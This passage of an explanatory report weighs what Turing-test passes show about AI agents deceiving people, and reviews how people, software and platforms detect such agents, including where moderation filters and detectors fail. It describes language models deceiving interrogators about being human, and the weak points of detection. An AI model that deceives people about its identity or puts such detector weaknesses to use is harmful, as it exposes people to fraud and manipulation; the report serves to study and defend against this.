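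Wellyanto and colleagues made the task harder by asking a machine to imitate one particular person. They gave a language model access to ten years of one researcher's messages and recruited 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. Interrogators chose the real researcher over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, the machine competed with a friend imitating the researcher, and interrogators chose the machine in 7. This second setup is closer to Turing's original question because it compares a machine's imitation with a human's. But the confidence interval for 7 out of 10 runs from about 40 to 89 percent, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat both results as only suggestive.

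Other variants change the medium or the judge. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tests spoken conversation, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives transcripts from Jones and Bergen's experiments to automated judges.

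## What a Turing test does and does not show about deception

When a model passes the Turing test, researchers and journalists often warn about fraud and propaganda. Jones and Bergen call the test "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people" and add that operators could use such models for social engineering or misinformation. Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to persuade others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product.

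The warning about human-like agents rests on two inferences: a machine that convinces people it is human in a Turing test can also do so in ordinary life, and once people believe it is human, it can get personal data from them and change their opinions. The test provides direct evidence only about whether people believe the machine is human.

A machine can pass a Turing test without convincing anyone that it is human, because it can score 50 percent if every interrogator is unsure and guesses. GPT-4.5's score of 73 percent is stronger evidence. It suggests that at least 46 percent of interrogators chose the machine for some reason other than luck, since half of the remaining 54 percent would have chosen it if they were all guessing. The share would be higher if some interrogators identified the human by more than luck. But an interrogator who finds the machine slightly more human than the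 other witness still doesn't have the settled trust that a fraudster needs.

### From the test to daily life

Interrogators in a Turing test have several advantages over the targets of a scam. They know that one witness is a machine, they spend the whole conversation trying to find out which, and they can compare its answers with a real person's. In the WhatsApp experiment, only one participant spotted the machine unaided, but nearly all picked it out once they knew it existed, which suggests that a warning makes a large difference.

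To pass the test, a machine also has to be judged the human in about half of its contests with real people, but a fraudster can profit from an agent that fools a much smaller share. If the agent writes to 10,000 people and 5 percent of them believe it is human, the fraudster has 500 targets.

In other ways, it is easier for a machine to pass as human in the test than in real life. The test ends after 5 or 15 minutes, so the machine has little time to contradict itself. Interrogators lose nothing by being wrong, and Jones and Bergen suggest that they might judge better if they were rewarded for correct answers or given practice and feedback. The machine also only has to seem human, whereas a fraudster's agent must eventually ask for something, and a request for money gives the target a reason to check who is asking.

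The evidence is mixed on whether interrogators are more accurate when they have more time. They could end the five-minute games early, and those who played longer were more accurate against LLaMa but less accurate against ELIZA. In the 15-minute games, interrogators who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Jones and Bergen think that tests of an hour or more would better show how models would perform in long-running social engineering.

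In a short text chat with someone who suspects nothing, the lack of a warning probably matters more than the test's lack of stakes, so a machine that passes the test would very likely pass as human there too. Confidence that one would notice offers little protection, because the Prolific workers' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict how accurate they were.

Passing a Turing test is much weaker evidence that a model can deceive someone in a relationship that lasts for weeks, where success depends largely on the software around the model. The WhatsApp experiment is better evidence because it also tested that software, although it ended before anyone asked for money.

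### Harm without a pass, and a pass without harm

An agent can do harm without passing as human. Participants in the trial by Zhan and colleagues gave personal details to agents they knew to be machines, and voters shifted their preferences after talking to chatbots that were openly AI. Seeming human can even be a handicap, since the AI that beat champion debaters lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed.

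Jones and Bergen argue that the worst harms are likely to occur where people do not know they are talking to an AI. This is plausible for romance fraud, because the victim sends money for the sake of a person who does not exist. The claim is less convincing for data collection and political persuasion, where an assistant that is openly an AI and has millions of users may achieve more than one posing as a human friend.

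One kind of harm does depend on the agent passing as human, even if it never asks for anything. Jones and Bergen use the term "counterfeit people" for systems that imitate humans well, and warn that they could devalue real conversation the way counterfeit money devalues a currency. Critics of the Reddit experiment similarly worried that members would stop trusting that they were talking to people.

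An agent can also pass as human and obtain nothing, just as most people who ask a stranger for a bank password would be refused. More than half of the participants in the WhatsApp experiment declined to install the machine's app, although nearly all of them thought it was a person. Even more declined to install the real human's app.

Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Their result shows that a machine can replace an ordinary person in a short chat, which is only part of a scam worker's job. The human witnesses in their study were students and paid participants, and none of them was steering a victim towards an investment. Evidence that a machine could stand in for an experienced scam worker would be a stronger basis for predicting harm, because the machine should then be about as successful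 as human fraudsters already are.

In a Turing test, the interrogator asks about the witness's job and daily life, whereas a data-gathering agent has to get the other person to answer such questions. Interrogators who judged witnesses by how the witnesses handled questions were among the most accurate, and one objected that a witness "always asks question back". Asking questions back might therefore make a machine do worse in the test, even though it helps the machine collect data.

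No published study appears to have tested directly whether agents with higher Turing test scores are better at obtaining users' data or changing their opinions. Researchers could give agents with different scores the same hidden goal, then compare how much data each obtained and how far it moved users' opinions.

### Turing's question about thinking

A Turing test score would be better evidence about harm if it measured general intelligence, because an intelligent machine could presumably also plan a fraud or win an argument. Turing did have intelligence in mind. He thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words "machine" and "think", so he proposed his game instead. As Jones and Bergen summarise his reasoning, people who cannot tell the machine from the human have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

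An early critic, Gunderson, compared Turing to someone selling an "all-purpose" vacuum cleaner that only sucks up dust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends Turing, arguing that a machine that excelled at the game would be good at other tasks too, because conversation draws on memory, arithmetic, an understanding of games and politics, and much else. This defence works only if interrogators test those abilities, which they rarely did in the games Jones and Bergen ran.

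### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. He pointed out that judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical, or accept a mindless one because people are gullible, as their reactions to ELIZA had shown. To avoid relying on judges, he considered defining conversational intelligence more strictly, as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He then described an unintelligent machine that has this capacity.

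People could type an enormous but finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagined programmers listing every one in which the machine's side makes sense, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the interrogator replies, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

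Block's machine would converse sensibly for an hour, but he held that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compared it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

One reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block himself discussed a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences for each of about 100 turns, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test the machine could pass. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, or 16.7 bits a second. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so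 a memory of N bits lasts for at most

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds

Shieber generously assumed that a machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus. A memory the size of the universe could then hold enough answers for about 37 seconds of conversation. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a machine retrieving answers from that memory could converse for only about 27 seconds.

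The same formula shows that current language models can't be looking up whole conversations, as Block's machine does. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, or about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter. A table that size could only hold conversations of up to about eight words, or two and a half seconds, yet the model passed a 15-minute test.

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be conceivable. He also suggested that a smaller machine with some recorded conversations and a few of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly accepts that even if physics rules out the giant table, there may be other ways to simulate conversation without intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion on different grounds, arguing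 that the machine's use of language, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

On a more modest defence of Turing, passing the test is evidence of intelligence but not proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence is stronger when the games are long and numerous and the interrogators are skilled. By that standard, a pass after a few minutes with untrained interrogators is only weak evidence.

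Block's objection that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up stored replies, without being intelligent, matters much less for deception. A user who tells such a machine her salary has disclosed it, however the machine produces its replies. Human gullibility also makes the test a poor measure of intelligence, but it is part of what a test of deception should measure.

### French's seagulls

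French (1990) accepted in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* that a machine that passed the test would be intelligent, but he thought the test useless because passing requires specifically human intelligence. He imagined an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there agree to certify that a machine can fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen, a test that helicopters, jets and even bats would fail.

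French argued that interrogators could use questions that draw on unconscious associations, which he called subcognitive questions, to expose any machine that had not lived a human life. For example, people recognise "butter" as a word faster after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog". An interrogator could measure such differences in a group of volunteers the day before the test, then see which witness showed the same pattern. French thought ratings would also work. He expected most people to find "Flugly" a plausible name for a teddy bear but not for a glamorous film star, and to rate pens higher as weapons than grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

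Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer could find such associations in text. His method used a search engine covering 350 million web pages to count how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near words such as "bear" and "actress". On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated "Flugly" 10 for a teddy bear, 2 for an accountant in a comedy film and 1 for an actress, the same order French had given. However, the two low ratings were based on only four matching pages and one matching page respectively, and the high rating was probably due largely to bears called Fluffy. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* countered that the method failed on other simple questions because it ignored context and the relations between words.

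French later conceded part of the point. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (French, 2012), he asked readers to press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down and try to separate each pair of opposing fingers. A machine without hands could not discover for itself that the ring fingers won't move apart, but it might find the answer online. French allowed that a machine with enough records of human experience might acquire associations like ours. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (French, 2012), he still predicted that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future.

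Models have since passed the standard test, and questions about human experience were among the least useful for exposing them. French's prediction was therefore wrong for untrained interrogators, though he had in mind a harder test, in which interrogators could ask anything and the questions were carefully prepared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few interrogators would think of such questions. Most people chatting with a stranger online wouldn't think of them either.

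His criticism that the test checks for human traits is stronger, and Turney agreed with it. Those traits matter a great deal for deception, because an agent posing as a person has to imitate them.

### A test of humanlikeness and a game about lying

Bergen reaches a similar view from his own experiments. He told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, since AI can already answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. The models succeeded by making humanlike mistakes rather than by showing how much they knew. Interrogators' expectations can change, so a model that passes today may fail once people learn how it tends to respond.

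Jones described the test to UC San Diego as "a game about lying for the models" and added that they seem to be really good at it. The models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, so their success shows that they can deceive people about their identity when instructed to, not that they would do so unprompted. The test covered only this lie, whereas a fraudster's agent would also have to make people believe in an investment or an emergency.

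The human witnesses, by contrast, only had to tell the truth about being human. Jones and Bergen note that some passages in Turing's paper suggest a version in which a man and a machine both pretend to be women. This version would probably be harder for interrogators, because both witnesses would be deceiving them. It would also compare a machine's skill at deception with a person's more fairly.

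The table shows how far a pass alone supports various claims about an agent.

| Claim | Support from a pass | Extra measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people who are looking for a machine cannot reliably identify it in a short text chat | Supports | None for similar people and chats |
| People who suspect nothing would take it for a person in a short text chat | Supports, indirectly | How often people become suspicious without a warning |
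| It could pass as human for weeks | Weakly supports | A trial of the finished agent lasting several weeks |
| It would fool experts or people with money at stake | Weakly supports | Tests with trained interrogators and rewards for correct verdicts |
| It is intelligent | Weakly supports, and philosophers disagree | Long tests by skilled interrogators, other tasks, and evidence of how it produces its answers |
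| It can obtain personal data | Does not support | The number of true details it obtains, compared with a benign agent |
| It can change opinions | Does not support | Opinions before and after a conversation, compared with a control group |
| Its influence depends on seeming human | Does not support | A randomized comparison of the same agent with and without an AI label |
| It would deceive people without being told to | Does not support | Tests in which nobody instructs it to deceive |
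| Agents that fail the test are harmless | Does not support | Data obtained, compliance and attitude shift among people who know the agent is a machine |

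## Detecting an agent during and after a conversation

An interrogator in a Turing test can use only the conversation to judge whether a partner is human. Outside the test, a person can make the same judgment during a chat, software can analyze the transcript, and a platform can examine how accounts behave and how they are linked. These methods rely on different signals and fail in different ways, so the accuracy of one is a poor guide to the accuracy of the others.

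### What a person can notice

Untrained people who question a partner by text do no better than chance against the best models. Scammers have a stronger reason than paid participants to spot a machine, because time they spend on one earns them nothing. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that plays potential victims and waits for scammers to write to them. In most of its conversations, scammers asked questions that tested whether the victim was real, and in 20 percent they asked for a selfie. Conversations with at least ten turns still averaged 44 messages and 7.8 days.

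Experienced deceivers with money at stake often kept talking to a machine for days. This is only indirect evidence that they believed it was human, since nobody could ask them. Human reviewers also approved or edited some of the replies.

Gressel and colleagues suggest that users give a suspicious conversation partner a small task that people do better than language models, such as counting or judging positions in space, but they did not test the idea. Such tasks may stop working as models improve, and a human fraudster would pass them.

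Speech gives people more clues than text does. In *Human or Machine?*, 397 people listened to short recorded conversations and decided whether one of the speakers was human. The machines were nine speech-to-speech systems, which take in speech and answer aloud. Some recordings instead contained only synthetic voices reading a script. The researchers gave the same task to nine ready-made AI models and to a judge they had trained for it.

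| Who was speaking | People right | Best ready-made AI judge right | Purpose-built judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 70% | 58% | 95% |
| Speech-to-speech system | 84% | 73% | 97% |
| Synthetic voices reading a script | 64% | 58% | 93% |
| All recordings | 73% | 63% | 96% |

None of the nine systems passed, and listeners took them for human in only 7 to 31 percent of judgments. What the systems said was nearly as coherent as human conversation, but their rhythm was too regular, they put little stress on important words, and they agreed and apologised too much. Listeners who knew the most about AI were right 79 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who knew the least.

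The best ready-made judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 63 percent. A judge that called every speaker a machine would have scored 67 percent, because two-thirds of the recordings in the test set were artificial. Some models were instead biased towards calling speakers human. GPT-4o's audio model recognised 96 percent of the humans but only 27 percent of the speech-to-speech systems. Reports of a detector's accuracy should therefore give separate figures for humans and machines.

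The purpose-built judge did far better, but it was trained on recordings from the same collection. All the machine conversations were recorded in one studio, while many of the human ones came from older collections, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise recording conditions. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it also succeeded with synthetic voices, which were not in its training data. The researchers also tested it on three outside collections and found it 97 percent accurate, but none of these included a new speech-to-speech system.

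The listeners judged recordings, typically 20 to 60 seconds long, of conversations they had not taken part in, so they could not ask questions. The researchers had also evened out the pauses between speakers and removed recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI. A person on a live call would have those clues, but would also have to keep up their own side of the conversation.

### What a flag is worth

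Test accuracy alone is not enough to predict how often a detector's warnings would be right in daily life, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversation partners that are machines.

Suppose 1,000 people each talk to a stranger, and 50 of the strangers, or one in twenty, are machines. Judges as good as the listeners in the speech test would recognise 83.6 percent of the machines, or about 42. They would also wrongly flag 29.7 percent of the 950 humans, or about 282. Of the 324 strangers flagged, only 42 would be machines, which is 13 percent. In general:

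share of flags that are right = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, s the share of machines the judge recognises, and f the share of humans the judge wrongly flags. If half the strangers were machines, as in many experiments, 74 percent of the flags would be right.

The share of humans wrongly flagged as machines matters most when machines are rare. Listeners recognised 87 percent of the humans in English recordings and 70 percent in Chinese ones. At the English rate, and with the same success at recognising machines, about 25 percent of flags would be correct. Even for the purpose-built judge, only about half would be. Judges who recognise 84 percent of machines could wrongly flag only about one human in 200 if nine in ten of their flags were to be correct.

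The one-in-twenty rate is an assumption, and nobody has reliable figures for machines. The nearest published figure is for fake accounts, which made up about 4 percent of Facebook's daily users worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth, according to Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026). But people run many fake accounts by hand, and the share will be higher among strangers who write first than among a user's existing contacts.

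A weak flag can still be useful if acting on it is easy and does little harm. In the example, a flag raises the chance that a stranger is a machine from 5 to 13 percent, and not getting a flag lowers it to about 1 percent. A 13 percent chance is enough to justify another question or a video call, but not a ban from a platform, since 87 percent of those banned would be human.

### Software that reads the transcript

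Software can look for patterns that people miss. Statistical detectors calculate how likely a language model would be to produce each word, since machine-written text tends to contain more high-probability words than human writing does. Another method is to prompt a general language model to judge from the transcript whether a participant is a machine. This method can take meaning into account, such as whether a reply fits the question.

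*Inverse Turing Bench* compares these methods on 557 pairs of transcripts from the five-minute Turing tests run by Jones and Bergen. Each pair comes from a single game, and the judge has to pick the transcript with the human witness.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 89.4% | Similar | Similar |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
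| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| The original human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

A persona prompt misled the language models almost as badly as people, but it barely affected GPTZero, which the researchers class as a statistical detector. However, GPTZero was right in only 59 percent of the pairs that included ELIZA, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. ELIZA's stock phrases lack the statistical patterns of a modern language model, so GPTZero is better described as a detector of language models than of machines in general. Using GPTZero together with a language model might cover both weaknesses, but the researchers did not test this.

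GPTZero's 89.4 percent accuracy also depends on having two transcripts and deciding which looks more human. When it judged the machine's or the human's messages from one transcript alone, its accuracy fell to 77.4 percent. A user with one suspicious match on a dating app also has only one transcript to judge. If GPTZero misjudged humans and machines equally often, and one partner in twenty were a machine, only about 15 percent of the partners it flagged as machines would be machines.

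Other features of the benchmark probably inflate the software's results. The best judges are newer than the models they judged and may have trained on text from those models. The interrogators were also trying to expose a machine, so their transcripts probably contain more clues than an ordinary chat would. Longer transcripts did not consistently help any of the leading judges, which is a reason to doubt that waiting for more messages will alone make a detector reliable.

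### Why moderation filters miss a friendly scam

AI companies also offer developers moderation filters, which check messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested whether three of these filters would detect a romance-baiting scam. Ethical rules prevented them from sending victims' real messages to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 seven-day conversations based on a scammer's playbook. Three experts reviewed 40 percent of these conversations. The researchers counted a conversation as flagged if any message in it triggered the filter.

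| Conversations (250 of each kind) | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online-shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The paper's main result is that the filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations as scams, although they flagged some. The researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, classed an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Each conversation contained 210 to 350 messages, so a filter had many chances to make such a mistake. The 18.8 percent flag rate is therefore not evidence that the filter partly recognised the scam.

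Llama Guard caught most of the tax scams because they contain threats and urgent demands for money. A romance-baiting scammer instead spends weeks asking how someone slept and what they had for lunch. Friends send the same messages, so a filter strict enough to block the scammer's would also block theirs. The scammer's messages are harmful because of the false identity behind them and the request that comes later, neither of which appears in the message being checked. The request may also come from a different person on a different app.

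The test covered only the friendly stages of the scam, before anyone mentions an investment platform. OpenAI's and Google's filters screen mainly for abuse and hate, and they also missed the tax scams. The result shows that these filters are unsuited to detecting such scams, but it doesn't show that no software could detect them.

Gressel and colleagues recommend judging how a whole conversation develops. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *AI-in-the-Loop*, propose a way to do this. Their system gives each incoming message a scam score, then combines the scores either by adding them up or by keeping a running average that favours recent messages:

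new average = φ × latest score + (1 − φ) × previous average, with φ = 2 / (T + 1)

T is the number of messages so far. Suppose every message scores a harmless 0.05 until one proposes an investment and scores 0.9. If that is the 19th message, its weight φ is 0.1 and the average rises to 0.135. If it is the 199th, φ is 0.01 and the average rises only to 0.059. Adding up the scores instead would overstate the risk of long conversations. 200 harmless messages would total 10, making a long friendship look more dangerous than a short scam. Hossain and colleagues therefore add another score based on the conversation as a whole, and detecting a slow scam would have to depend mostly on that score.

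Fraud detectors also face the base-rate problem. Hossain and colleagues cite a system that warned people during live phone calls with 92 percent accuracy. If one call in 100 were fraudulent and the system were equally accurate on fraudulent and legitimate calls, about 10 percent of its warnings would be correct. People might accept so many false alarms from a discreet on-screen message, but not from a system that cut off the call.

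### Accounts and the links between them

A platform has information that isn't in the transcript, such as when someone created an account, which device it runs on and which other accounts behave the same way. This information stays the same even if a language model writes better. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find targets for gift-card fraud. The posts looked like ordinary clickbait, which users seldom think to report as a scam. The network could be linked because a small number of devices ran a very large number of accounts, and because the posts contained coded strings, probably for tracking the campaign.

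An account that has not yet done anything cannot be detected by its behaviour. Meta also disabled about 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that had barely posted or made contacts. The company believes someone was storing them so that they would look established when scammers used them. Software had apparently generated their Hindi names, some of which no Hindi speaker could pronounce. These names and certain registration details exposed the accounts before they approached anyone.

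Such numbers measure how much a platform removes, but not how much it misses or how many genuine users it removes by mistake. Meta removed 10.9 million accounts linked to scam centres in 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Without an estimate of how many remained, readers cannot tell whether that total reflects better detection or more scams. Influence campaigns can also involve few accounts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed 35 accounts, some posing as everyday Americans, that had attracted thousands of followers.

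Coordination between accounts does not show that they are automated. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) analyses 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X, which published 495 million posts in less than two years, or about 670 each. People, simple scripts and language models can all produce that pattern, so the number of accounts is not a count of conversational agents.

Independent researchers can measure detection errors if they already know the status of some accounts. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) represented each Twitter account's activity as a string of symbols for posts, replies, shares and pauses, then measured how much the string changed from one session to the next. Genuine users' behavior changed moderately, while bots' behavior often changed very little or a great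 deal. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways.

The researchers report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of targets found). A score of 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Botnet that used ChatGPT | Average of 32 influence campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing the same posts | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Being active at the same times | 0.99 | 0.76 |
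| Similar changes in behaviour | 0.94 | 0.88 |

Two older detection methods were almost perfect on the AI-powered botnet because its accounts shared similar content on unusual schedules. They did much worse on campaigns run by governments and other political actors, some of which employ people. Using a language model therefore doesn't in itself make accounts hard to find, and a method's success against one botnet is weak evidence that it will work on another.

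The 0.88 also overstates how well the method would work on a real platform. Half of the accounts in each campaign's test were coordinated, whereas most accounts on a real platform are not. If one account in twenty were coordinated and the error rates stayed the same, only about 30 percent of flagged accounts would actually be coordinated. The method was also trained on other accounts from the same campaign, which a platform would not have when a new campaign begins.

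In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors against campaigns written by a language model. They added invented channels to a copy of data from 195 real channels on Telegram, a messaging app, and posted nothing publicly. Detectors that look for a surface similarity, such as identical text, worked only on campaigns that had that similarity. A detector that compares the meaning of posts, even across languages, found every busy campaign but did poorly on quieter ones.

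For the quieter campaigns, this detector would rank a random campaign channel above a random ordinary one 87 to 94 percent of the time. With about 195 ordinary channels, roughly 12 to 25 of them would still look more suspicious than a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would find at most one campaign channel.

The rate of mistakes also varied by community. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to find 80 percent of the channels in the hardest campaign, it wrongly flagged 30 percent of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. Another detector, which compares wording, wrongly flagged five of only eight Israeli channels during a crisis. Channels that relay the same news agencies resemble a campaign whatever their politics. A platform that acted on such flags without review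 could silence one side of a conflict, so it should check its error rates for each community.

Platforms also cannot follow conversations that move elsewhere. In 63 percent of Chatterbox's conversations, the scammer asked to switch to another app, usually WhatsApp. The first platform then has a record of only a friendly introduction, and on the second the two people appear to know each other already. If the second app is encrypted, its operator cannot read the messages. Companies can partly compensate by sharing information. Meta found one fraud network by starting from email addresses that an American organisation against elder fraud had passed on.

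### Agents that keep scammers talking

Defenders also use conversational agents for scambaiting, which means posing as a victim to waste scammers' time or learn how they work. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes two simple early programs. "Lenny" stalled phone scammers with recorded clips, and Re:Scam answered scam emails from fixed templates. Language models can keep a conversation going long enough to reach the part investigators most want to see.

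In slow scams, scammers give payment details late. Chatterbox posed as 37 invented people with consistent biographies and talked to 568 scammer accounts over seven weeks in 2025. When scammers gave a cryptocurrency address or the name of a payment account, they typically did so after 70 to 75 messages. They gave a cryptocurrency address in only 2.9 percent of all conversations, and in 7.7 percent of those that moved to WhatsApp. Such details can help investigators trace payments and ask companies to block accounts, and the transcripts can help train fraud detectors on real scams instead of invented ones.

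The language model cost about $2 a day at the busiest time, not counting the human reviewers. They approved the first ten exchanges with each new contact and ended any conversation that wasn't clearly a scam. Chatterbox also never wrote first and never tried to revive a conversation. These rules protect people who have dialled a wrong number, but they make the system harder to expand.

The scammers had not consented to being studied. An ethics board accepted the deception and judged the risk to them minimal. However, Gressel and colleagues report that trafficked workers who miss their quotas face threats of violence, so wasting a scammer's time could hurt someone who is also a victim. This objection applies more strongly to scambaiting meant only to waste time than to a study that collects evidence against the people in charge.

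Hossain and colleagues propose letting an agent take over a real user's chat, with the user's consent, once the scam score passes a threshold. The agent drafts several replies and picks one that should keep the scammer interested without revealing personal data. With stricter safety settings, the agent leaked less data but was less engaging. Blocking the scammer would be safer for most users, who gain little from continuing the conversation under their own name.

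*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly measured how engaging scambaiting agents are and have hardly explored what happens when the scammer is also automated. An automated scammer loses almost nothing by talking to another program all day, so time wasted would no longer be a useful measure of success, but getting the scammer's payment address would be as valuable as before.

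### Whether to look for a machine or a fraud

For now, most scammers appear to be human. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reports an August 2026 talk by Ariana Mirian, co-founder of the security company BeeSafe AI, about more than 1,000 scam conversations her company's agents had held. She said humans were still on the other end "for the most part". Her team had to infer this from the conversations, and both people and software are bad at telling humans from AI that way. But Meta's investigators also found that AI has not automated fraud from start to finish, which is consistent with the accounts of scam insiders.

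A machine detector is therefore a poor fraud detector. Suppose that a hypothetical group of 1,000 strangers includes 50 machines and 20 fraudsters, and that five of the fraudsters are machines. A perfect machine detector would flag all 50 machines, 45 of which are not fraudsters, and would miss the 15 human fraudsters. Detection is even less useful when people send machine-written text, because it may flag both a trafficked worker who pastes in ChatGPT's replies and an honest person who uses ChatGPT to translate.

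Someone whose new friend recommends an investment needs to know whether it is a fraud. The warning signs are a request for money, an unfamiliar trading site and a move to another app, and these signs point to fraud whether a person or a program is typing. Banks also need to detect fraud, and can act on a suspicious payment without seeing the conversation. For both the victim and the bank, trying to work out whether the partner is human is mostly a waste of time, and it could do harm if finding out that the partner is human makes the victim trust a scammer.

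Detecting whether a machine wrote a message is more useful to people who need to know this regardless of what the message says. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView wanted to keep out undisclosed AI even when its arguments were good. A researcher who pays people to answer a survey has a similar interest, as does a regulator checking whether a company labels its chatbot as required. These users can often collect many messages from one account or operator before acting, so a weak detector is more useful to them than to someone judging a single chat.

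Platforms gain most from looking for coordination, because one link between accounts can expose thousands of them at once, whether a person or a machine writes the messages. Companies that supply language models already know that a machine is writing, so they need to recognise a harmful purpose. They can search all of a customer's conversations for one persona that befriends hundreds of strangers.

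None of these methods would reliably catch the agents in the trial by Zhan and colleagues, which were openly artificial, asked for no money and needed no network of fake accounts. To detect such a hidden purpose, someone would have to read the operator's instructions, test the agent with invented users or trace where people's answers go.

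## Choosing disclosure rules and other protections

Many protections work even if no one has detected the agent. The law can require operators to disclose that their agents are machines, banks can hold back payments, and companies can limit what their own chatbots store. Each protection addresses only one part of what an agent does, so the choice depends on which part causes the harm.

| Protection | What it addresses | What gets past it |
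|---|---|---|
| Label saying "this is an AI" | Hidden identity | Agents that are openly machines, and operators who ignore the law |
| Notice of the agent's purpose | Hidden purpose | Operators who lie about the purpose |
| Proof-of-personhood credential | Scale | A real person who lets a machine write |
| Check through a second channel | Impersonation of a known person or company | Invented people whom nobody else knows |
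| Payment delay | Request for money | Victims who still believe the story afterwards |
| Limits on what an agent asks for and stores | Request for data, and its reuse | Dishonest operators, and facts a model infers |

### The European duty to disclose an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that users learn they are dealing with an AI. The provider is whoever develops a system or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A firm that builds a companion app on another company's model is therefore normally the provider of that app. The amended text, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces, requires a clear notice no later than the first interaction.

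Providers need not give notice if it would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person that they are dealing with an AI. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report a crime. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, advises reading the "obvious" exception narrowly. It also limits the duty to disclose to genuine two-way exchanges between the AI and a person, without a human intermediary. The duty therefore appears not to cover scam workers who copy ChatGPT's replies into WhatsApp, the use of AI that scam insiders described most often.

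Two other paragraphs of Article 50 cover text, but neither requires a visible label on a private message. One requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can read, but a user on a dating app would not see the mark. The other requires organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility.

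National authorities do most of the enforcement and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, so it could cover a scam compound in Cambodia that uses an agent to write to people in Germany. But people already committing fraud are unlikely to obey a labelling rule, so the duty mainly changes what lawful companies do.

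The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (published on EUR-Lex). Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* describes Article 50 as largely untouched. The regulation gave providers of systems already on the market four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add the machine-readable marks. It did not extend the deadline for telling users that they are talking to an AI.

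### The European ban on harmful manipulation

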